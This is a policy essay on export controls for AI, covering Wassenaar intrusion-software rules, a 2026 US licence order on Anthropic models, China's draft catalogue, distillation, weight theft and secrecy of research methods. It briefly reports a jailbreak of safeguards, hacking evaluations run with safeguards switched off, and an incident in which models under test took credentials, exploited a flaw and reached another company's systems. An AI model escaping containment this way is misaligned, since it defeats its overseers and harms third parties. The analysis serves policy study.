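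Covington's *Wassenaar cyber-surveillance controls and US exceptionalism* (2018) traces the entry to proposals by France and the United Kingdom. Under the definition it gives, a program is intrusion software if it was specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The program must also extract or change data, or make another program carry out instructions from outside.

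The entry covered equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains that the drafters were targeting the systems that a spyware customer runs on its servers. They hoped this would leave legitimate researchers unaffected.

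Security researchers objected that defenders use the same techniques as attackers. To find out whether a flaw is dangerous, researchers often write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Companies also hire testers to attack their networks with realistic tools. An article in Just Security questioned whether there was any real difference between a tester's rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and the tool that installs it. If there isn't, controlling only the installation tool does not protect the tester.

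The clause on technology caused even more concern. An explanation of how to exploit a flaw could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so a researcher might need a licence to report the flaw to a software company in another country. Under the American rules on deemed exports, two colleagues of different nationalities could need a licence to discuss the flaw in their own office. An opinion article in The Hill warned that defenders would also need licences to share control software while taking down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Defenders could not sensibly wait weeks for a licence during an attack.

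BIS proposed rules to implement the entry in 2015 but dropped them after the technology industry protested. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States update*, the US government promised to seek the removal of the intrusion software controls. The other members kept the controls but agreed to changes in December 2017. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, reports that the changes protected vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedowns. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement* described the wording as still too broad. BIS adopted a version of the controls in 2021, with exceptions for much defensive work.

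The effect on the spyware trade is much less clear than the effect on researchers. Italy withdrew HackingTeam's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But the Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to many governments with the approval of Israel, which follows the Wassenaar list without being a member. A licence requirement lets a government refuse a sale, but some governments want the sale to go ahead. Because buyers and sellers keep their contracts secret, nobody has a reliable count of how many sales the Wassenaar entry prevented.

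### When can a government control software?

Both histories suggest that software is easier to control under five conditions. Closed AI models, whose developers keep the weights private, meet several of them:

| Condition | Encryption before the 1970s | Encryption in the 1990s | Intrusion software | Closed AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few holders | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Secrecy before release | Mostly | No | Partly | Yes, for weights |
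| Dependence on the supplier's updates or servers | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Narrow definition | No | No | Improved in 2017 | Difficult |
| No equivalent abroad | Partly | No | No | Only at the frontier |

Software is easier to control when few organizations hold it, because officials need someone to give orders to. Diffie and Landau argue that the encryption rules assumed a finished product from an identifiable manufacturer, and that they broke down when loose groups of programmers around the world wrote the software together. Only a few companies make the strongest closed AI models, and governments know where those companies are.

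Users of closed models also depend on their supplier more than users of encryption or spyware did. Anyone with a copy of PGP could use it indefinitely without further help from Zimmermann. Spyware customers need new exploits when phone makers fix the old flaws, so the seller keeps some control. The developer of a closed AI model can cut its customers off at once, as Anthropic did after the June 2026 order.

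Defining which AI models to control is much harder. A key length is precise, but Diffie and Landau point out that encryption good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. A limit on training operations is also precise, but a model above it can serve a hospital or an army. The export limit on encryption became stricter in practice as faster computers made 40-bit keys easier to break, whereas a limit of 10²⁶ operations becomes looser as better algorithms let developers build stronger models without exceeding it.

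A government could instead define a model by what it can do, but this would repeat the difficulty with intrusion software, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the engineers who repair them. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any new ones should be narrow. The narrowest control would name individual models, but officials would then have to make a new decision with almost every release.

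The availability of foreign equivalents is the condition most likely to change. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test in which British and American government evaluators compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with closed models. The evaluators asked the models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside a web browser. The strongest closed models gained full control over what the software ran in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

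A customer who lost access to the best American models in July 2026 would therefore have lost a real advantage, but could have downloaded a model that sometimes completed a break-in. The test may overstate that advantage for ordinary customers, because the evaluators had switched off safeguards that normally make the closed models refuse such tasks.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the conditions that make closed models controllable, and copies can then spread as copies of the encryption program PGP did. But PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while a large open-weight model still needs chips that governments may be able to restrict.

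## Can governments control who gets a trained model?

A government that wants to restrict a trained model can control who receives the file of weights, who may use the model while it runs on the developer's servers, or which of its answers reach which people. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates these three targets because American export law fits some of them much better than others. They also differ in how much of the model's capability a recipient gains. A person with the weights and enough chips can use the model for anything, indefinitely and unmonitored. A remote user gets only what the developer permits, and the developer can read the questions and close the account. A single answer provides the least, unless it contains working attack code.

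### The American entry for model weights

The US government first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which is better known for capping chip exports. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before the entry could be properly tested.

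The entry left out published weights, just as American export regulations exclude software that its makers have already distributed widely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exception to First Amendment values of free access to information. The exception is also practical, because a licence requirement lets officials refuse particular transfers, which they cannot do once anyone can download the file. But a developer could escape the control by publishing its model, which would spread the weights much further than any single export.

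The threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which took fewer operations to train. The entry also covered only people who receive the model file, and the Anthropic customers the government wanted to block in June 2026 never receive it.

### The order of June 2026

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model, Mythos, had on its own found critical security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for testing such models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

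Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models that Anthropic had already released, the widely used Fable 5 and the more specialised Mythos 5. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes the 24 hours beforehand. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees.

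The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak exposing a few minor flaws. It said the government already knew of these flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. It also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

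According to both accounts, somebody got past the safeguards. The question for non-proliferation is whether Fable 5 then gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order removed one source of an ability while another remained available, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. The order also came amid a political dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the June order. This does not prove that the security concern was a pretext, but Commerce published no evidence that would let outsiders rule that out.

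Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. A provider can see a customer's payment card and network address, but neither establishes citizenship. The order still allowed an American in Paris to use Fable 5, but not a French engineer in New York unless she had permanent residence. Within hours the company switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task.

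Rozenshtein points out that the restriction on employees could also deny model access to the researchers best placed to repair its safeguards. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that such a ban locks out most engineers at American laboratories, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rules do not count as foreign persons.

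On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 came back a few days later with tighter safeguards. Rasser says public access returned on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, while Woodward and Rogoyski say international access returned on 1 July.

### Is remote use an export?

Lawyers almost immediately questioned the order, which Commerce had issued as an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters usually concern dealings with specific parties, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Harvard Law Review found it odd that Commerce relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a fixed set of countries, including Russia, China and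 Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models served.

The main dispute is over what counts as an "export". The Commerce Department can require a licence to send an item out of the country, or to release controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside it. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the easiest case, since they are the technology itself. Giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic direct access to them is probably a release. A customer, however, receives only answers to questions. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the customer never sees them, the model's design or its source code.

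Earlier decisions by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) favour the customer. Since 2009, BIS had treated computing over a network as a service outside its regulations. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology.

Commerce has two arguments in reply, both about what leaves the server. The first is that a rival could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation, and so copy part of the model's ability without obtaining the file. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code. An expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model count as a release.

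The other argument is that an individual answer could itself be an export. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. The user clearly receives any such information in an answer. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably works for specific dangerous answers. It is much weaker as a basis for banning all use, most of which has nothing to do with attacks. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too poor to separate attack-related use from the rest, which is the fact in dispute. The letter also named the models and did not mention particular answers.

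On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. It argues that no statute gives Commerce this power, and it invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic importance. The Supreme Court relied on that doctrine in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion also argues that a model's answers are informational materials, which Congress has placed beyond the President's emergency economic powers. The Treasury has used those powers to ban some cloud services to Russia, so they come closer than export law to covering remote use. But the exception for informational materials makes them a risky legal basis for restricting a language model.

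The critics seem to read the text more accurately, but their reading did little to help Anthropic's customers, because the company obeyed the order within hours and access returned about a week after Legion filed. An order of this kind can achieve its purpose long before a court decides whether it was lawful.

Congress could settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. It would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads the vote as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that lawmakers were pursuing controls on remote access in the same month that the administration reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Act would not restrict any model by itself. Because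 entry 4E091 is gone, BIS would still have to list models again or name them one at a time.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips avoids the question by licensing chip deliveries instead. That method is hard to apply to models, because a developer that runs its own model on chips it already has receives nothing new for BIS to license.

### Model releases since June

OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, the day of the second letter. It gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, such a request amounted to an order. The Center is a firm opponent of the administration,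 but the sequence of events supports its argument. OpenAI's chief executive called the limited launch "bad news" but went along with it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June executive order had called for, but declined to publish it. Developers can ask what officials want, but a foreign company choosing a model to build on cannot know what might lead Washington to restrict one.

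Rasser would replace these arrangements with an agency set up by statute. It would have 30 days to review a model before release and 72 hours to check an urgent claim like Amazon's, and its remedies would rise with the danger:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Narrower access and fuller records |
| Dangerous ability behind weak safeguards | Temporary restrictions until the developer repairs them |
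| Acute threat to national security | Emergency order and classified review |

Remedies like these would mostly apply to all users, so providers would not have to determine anyone's citizenship. That makes the scheme more workable than the June order, but it would limit proliferation only indirectly, since a model that passes the review goes to foreign customers too. Staffing is a more immediate obstacle. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Rasser would build on, has completed more than 40 evaluations with about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024.

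Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block models that outside testers found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. So the quarrel between Anthropic and the administration was more about evidence and procedure than about whether a government should ever have such a power.

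### China's draft catalogue

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of controlled technologies on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and the public had until 15 November to comment. Effective immediately and until the final catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or passes into foreign ownership. The company must report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

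Chinese export law distinguishes prohibited technologies from restricted ones, which a company may export with a licence. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, sets out the criteria in the draft's annex. Exporting a large model is prohibited if its developer trained it on what Chinese law classes as core national data. A model is restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on data in the less sensitive class of "important" data
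- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The draft also prohibits exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restricts exports of technology for finding software flaws with it.

Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The parameter criterion is easy to check but a poor measure of danger, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls below it with 1.6 trillion yet ranks in the top ten, according to 荣. Which models meet the ranking criterion depends on whose ranking the ministry uses. No Chinese model would have qualified on the Artificial Analysis index of early December.

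The draft differs most from the American order on remote use. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the controls would not cover access through programming interfaces, websites, apps or software services, even if a restricted model produces the answers. They would cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad. A company that does so on its own foreign cloud, where it keeps control, could get an automatic licence.

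| | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Any model that meets a listed criterion |
| Reasons published | No | Yes |
| Sending weights abroad | Licence | Licence, sometimes automatic |
| Remote use by foreigners | Licence | No licence |
| Time to prepare | None | A month for comments, but registration at once |

China's draft rules suit a government that wants to keep ownership of a technology while its companies sell the use of it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could continue to expand abroad. The case of Manus, which developed a popular AI agent in China, helps to explain the interest in ownership. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion,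 but Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026. Under the draft rules, officials would learn of such a change of control in advance.

The ministry also defends the controls on safety grounds, telling Xinhua that tools for generating malicious code could endanger China and other countries if non-state groups acquired them. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes an analyst who calls the AI entries a new measure against proliferation. The exemption for remote use fits this aim less well. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign needed only an Anthropic account, and a foreign attacker could use a Chinese model in the same way.

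The draft changes little so far for published models. It excludes any technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also exceeds 2 trillion parameters, is not exempt because it is closed.

According to the ministry, open-sourcing a model that has not yet been published does count as an export, but officials will grant the licence automatically. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an account linked to state television as saying that companies can do business "as usual". Even so, Beijing would have a procedure it could later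 use to refuse an open release.

The Chinese government has considered tighter limits. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. In a speech at a Shanghai conference that month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and ensuring that AI stays secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

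### Open-weight models and the test of Kimi K3

As long as Chinese companies publish strong models, an American restriction on closed models denies foreigners only whatever closed models can do that the Chinese ones can't. The July 2026 test of Kimi K3's hacking abilities measured part of that gap. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI published the results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before the company was due to release the weights.

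The 41 browser flaws came from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that also scores how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. Taking over the simulated company network required 32 steps, about twenty hours' work for a human expert. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 percent | 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model |
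| Flaws that gave full control over what the software ran | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 for the strongest closed models |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 for the leading American models |
| Complete takeovers in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest closed models |

The gap is widest on the hardest task, turning a flaw in well-defended software into full control. On the weakly defended network, Kimi K3 is worse mainly because it is less reliable, and an attacker can partly make up for that by trying again. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²²). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt in a similar exercise at about £65, so 22 would cost around £1,400.

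A real network would be harder to attack than this calculation implies, because defenders react. The NCSC found that attacks by current models are fairly easy to detect, so the first failures could alert defenders. The 10 percent is also very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, but Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

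Supporters of control can reply that a gap of this size is worth protecting, though it may not last long. In March the NCSC reported that no public model could complete its simulated attack on a company from start to finish. Four months later an open-weight model completed a comparable simulation. The two simulations may differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough sign of the delay, but it is consistent with the estimates of a gap of several months between American and Chinese models generally.

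Restricting closed models may also lead users to switch to open ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and they say the timing was not a coincidence. Zhipu could not have trained the model in a day, so the order could at most have affected the release date and the advertising. Their usage figures are better evidence of a longer trend. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of use in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's users have already chosen to look beyond a single company's models, so the share among all AI users is probably much lower.

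The US government has no direct way to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. It can make large models harder to run by restricting chips, but that will not stop a well-funded group or a foreign government from running them. Only the Chinese government can prevent publication, and only for future models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think that attacks on Chinese interests with Chinese models might persuade that government to prevent publication. An agreement on open-weight releases would therefore have to include China, which would want to know what the United States would give up in return.

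### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival learn from a closed model without receiving its weights. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has frequently accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way.

Distillation gives a rival less than stealing the model would. The rival needs a fairly good model to start with, and chips to train it further. Its model improves mainly on the kinds of questions the rival asked, and what it learns reflects the original as it was when it answered them. But distillation can save the rival much of the experimenting that the original developer had to do.

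The provider sees every question, so it can look for customers who behave like a laboratory collecting training data. Suppose a rival wants ten million answers. One account asking a question every minute would need 19 years, and the provider would notice long before then. If the rival uses 5,000 accounts, each needs to ask only about 67 questions a day for a month, which is no more than a busy programmer might ask. The provider then has to find what the accounts have in common, such as payment details, network addresses or questions that together cover a subject too systematically.

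A developer can also try to limit distillation by showing users only the model's final answer, not its working, or by checking the identity of heavy users. These measures inconvenience honest customers too, but they may have some effect, since Ahmed counted a crackdown on distillation among the causes of China's difficulties in autumn 2026.

A ban on foreign users adds little to these checks. People willing to run thousands of false accounts can register them under American names. The ban would stop only users whom the provider can identify as foreign, and a provider that knows its users that well can already refuse the suspicious ones.

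### Theft of weights

A licence requirement does not stop theft, so preventing it depends on the developer's security. Serving a model worldwide makes this harder because the developer has to keep a copy of the weights in every data centre it uses, and the weights must stay in the processors' memory while the model is running. An attacker could steal the weights by gaining access to any one of these copies, either directly or through an employee.

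A leading laboratory's barriers can fail, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed. The company was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They blame OpenAI's inadequate isolation and its decision to weaken the safeguards, and consider talk of models "going rogue" a distraction. The incident was a failure to contain running models, not a theft of weights, but a thief would also look for connections that the owner believes do not exist.

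Developers can make a model's weights harder to steal by limiting how many people may read them, requiring two employees to approve any copying, keeping the file encrypted except inside the processor, and capping how much data can leave the network.

These measures should stop ordinary criminals. A state intelligence service is much harder to stop, since it can recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and wait for years. The rules on deemed exports, which sort staff by nationality, help only a little because the service can bribe or blackmail a citizen as easily as a foreigner.

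Governments could make strong security a condition of developing the most capable models. Few companies would have to comply, and a government could check compliance at home without any other country's agreement. The burden would fall largely on the companies' own researchers, who constantly copy and modify model weights in experiments and would have to ask permission more often. A company that accepts these delays risks losing its lead to rivals that don't, so companies are unlikely to secure their models well enough unless the rules bind all of them.

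## Can training data and algorithms be kept from spreading?

A country that can't get a model's weights may still be able to train its own if it has chips, methods and data. Export law already covers some methods and data, because it applies to information for making weapons as well as to the weapons. But it rarely covers the general methods and ordinary text used to train a frontier model.

### What export law covers

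In a paper for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains how the common control lists apply to AI. The lists separate software from "technology", which means information necessary for developing, producing or using a listed item such as a missile. Software needs a licence if a list describes it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for any of those purposes. Technology can take the form of formulae, diagrams or models, so it could include algorithms and training data. But it needs a licence only if it is "required" for the item to reach the performance that put it on the list. Basic scientific research and anything in the public domain are generally exempt.

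Suppose a company is building a missile that recognises radar vehicles from the air, and it wants three things from a foreign supplier:

| Item | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General learning algorithm | No licence | It has countless other uses and is usually public |
| Aerial photographs with every radar vehicle labelled | Licence, if the missile needs them to reach its listed performance | The labels show what the images are for |
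| Finished targeting model | Licence | Its makers designed it for a weapon |

Brockmann thinks a basic learning algorithm would usually fail the "required" test, even when the finished model is a controlled item. Raw images don't give anyone a military ability either. But people then select, label and trim the images for a purpose, and the more they do this, the easier it is for an official to tell what the purpose was. It also helps that many arms makers compile or commission their own datasets.

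An ordinary image-recognition model that the company buys and adapts is a harder case. The adapted version is software "modified" for a weapon, but the seller may also supply the original to farms and supermarkets. Catch-all controls cover unlisted items only if they are meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. In most other cases the seller needs no licence. Brockmann warns that controlling every widely useful model and dataset would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

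Even a clear rule is hard to enforce, because a dataset can leave the country as a download, with nothing for customs officers to inspect. Officials therefore have to audit companies afterwards, using digital forensics. Some researchers do not realise that they are exporters. Governments also interpret the two tests differently, so a dataset may need a licence in one country but not in its neighbour. Brockmann suggests that governments publish their interpretations and agree on which uses, such as fully autonomous weapons, deserve the strictest treatment.

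### How methods spread

Developers get most of their methods from published papers and code, which the public-domain exemption leaves uncontrolled. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 in DeepSeek-V3, and the other 12 came from papers by other organisations. The count of five may overstate DeepSeek's share, since developers tend to cite their own work.

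A leading laboratory can stop publishing, but its methods may still spread through spies or employees who change jobs. Scher points out that an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge. A frontier model's weights are a huge file, but an engineer could explain a better training method over lunch, which limits on outgoing data would not prevent.

Scher estimates that if the leading laboratories kept their methods secret, everyone else would have to rely on the open-source community, which is perhaps several months behind. That delay would be useful at first, but secrecy can't stop other researchers from making the same discoveries, and they may not need many chips to do so.

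### How many chips does research need?

Barnett went back to the paper that introduced each of the 36 innovations and added up the training runs it reported. These are four of them, with the speed of the researchers' computers converted to H100s:

| Method | Purpose | Operations | Speed in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits words into common pieces | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
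| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads training over the memory of many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Saves time and memory inside a transformer | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

The inventors of the transformer trained their models on one machine with eight older Nvidia processors, which together were less than a tenth as fast as an H100. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat all their training runs in about 28 hours.

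About half of the 36 innovations needed less computing speed than eight H100s provide. About half also needed no more total operations than training GPT-2 did, which eight H100s could perform in roughly a week. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

These figures leave out a lot of computing. Barnett counts the experiments in the published papers but not the failed attempts behind them or the later tests at larger scale. The study also omits closed laboratories and the later stages of training, where reinforcement learning has become much more important. However, most of these researchers had no shortage of chips, so they had little reason to use them sparingly. A team with fewer chips could run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

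The computing power needed to develop new algorithms is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, which would take a cluster of that size a month. Most universities could not afford this, but a company with as many chips as DeepSeek could easily do it.

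Small experiments can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements one at a time. Multiplying the individual gains together implied that the compute needed would fall by a factor of 21.7, but when the improvements were combined, it fell by a factor of 7.9. An influential 2020 rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text recommended too little text, partly because the researchers had worked with small models.

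The transformer is the best example of an idea whose benefit grows with scale, but its inventors needed only one machine to train it. A small group can therefore find an important method, though it may take a large laboratory to learn how important it is.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large-scale training, but suggests that developers may have found methods that work best with a lot of compute because they expected to have more of it every year. Developers who expected to stay short of chips would look for other methods. Chip controls could therefore push a rival towards algorithms that need few chips, which would be the hardest kind of AI development to detect.

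### Checking a ban on research

If useful research needs only a few chips, a government that wants to stop it has to watch researchers as well as data centres. Scher's 28 mechanisms for checking a halt to superintelligence research fall into four groups:

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants |
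| Declared laboratories | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review of papers before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what users ask models to do |
| Spread of models, methods and data | 3 | Better security at AI companies |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for an informant's family.

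Scher prefers automated checks for laboratories that have declared their work. An AI system would read a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would not learn the laboratory's trade secrets. The inspectors would still need to be sure the laboratory had submitted all its code and had not found a way to fool the system.

Inspectors could also spot undeclared training methods by reviewing the method behind every large training run. A secret team might develop a better method on a few hidden chips, but would want a large data centre to build a frontier model with it, and inspectors would probably be monitoring those centres.

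This check fails if the team also has a large secret data centre. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. For now, a secret project also needs people with rare skills. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have them, few enough for intelligence agencies to track many of them. A project that relied on AI agents would need only chips and the weights of a capable model, and would have few employees who might inform on it. Such projects may not be far off, since AI agents already do some of the leading laboratories' research.

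A ban could still have a large effect even if some violators weren't caught. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort put into it to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, because most companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. This estimate is speculative and assumes that people expect the ban to be enforced.

Some of the mechanisms would be very intrusive. Inspectors might give researchers lie-detector tests, monitor their work computers and approve their plans in advance. Scher warns that governments could abuse such powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. A government might accept these drawbacks to prevent a catastrophe, but it would find them much harder to justify if the goal were to preserve a commercial lead.

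### Can an idea be born secret?

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before governments required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how scientists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, held back papers that could have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper indicated that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and chose heavy water instead, but they never obtained enough of it.

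Congress made secrecy compulsory after the war. The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, makes information about producing atomic weapons or their nuclear material secret from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. This "born secret" rule applies to universities and private citizens as well as government laboratories. Scher cites it as a precedent for restricting AI algorithms.

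American courts have directly considered the rule only once. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, and no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified study of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher explain that the government can block a publication in advance only if it shows that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They expect a scheme for classifying AI research to face this test. Their analysis, like the encryption rulings, suggests that the First Amendment protects training algorithms better than model weights. Congress would also have to pass a new law, because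 no agency has the authority to classify AI research in this way.

A judge could understand what a hydrogen bomb would do, but the government would have a much harder time proving that a paper on more efficient training would surely lead to disaster, since the same method could improve a translation program. Its case would be stronger against a paper describing how to train a model for a particular weapon.

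Non-proliferation also depends more on secrecy for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. People who knew how a bomb worked still needed uranium or plutonium, which governments could guard, whereas anyone who learns a better training method can test it on ordinary AI chips.

Companies can keep their own methods secret without raising a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. Many already do so for commercial reasons. But they protect what gives them an advantage over competitors, which may not include everything that would be dangerous if it spread.

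### Which data is scarce?

Web text is even harder to contain than algorithms, because anyone can collect it. Other data is scarce because it is expensive to produce or because few people can collect it. Armed forces have pictures of equipment and battlefields that outsiders can't take. Biological measurements need laboratories and skilled staff. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of part of a National Academies report, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

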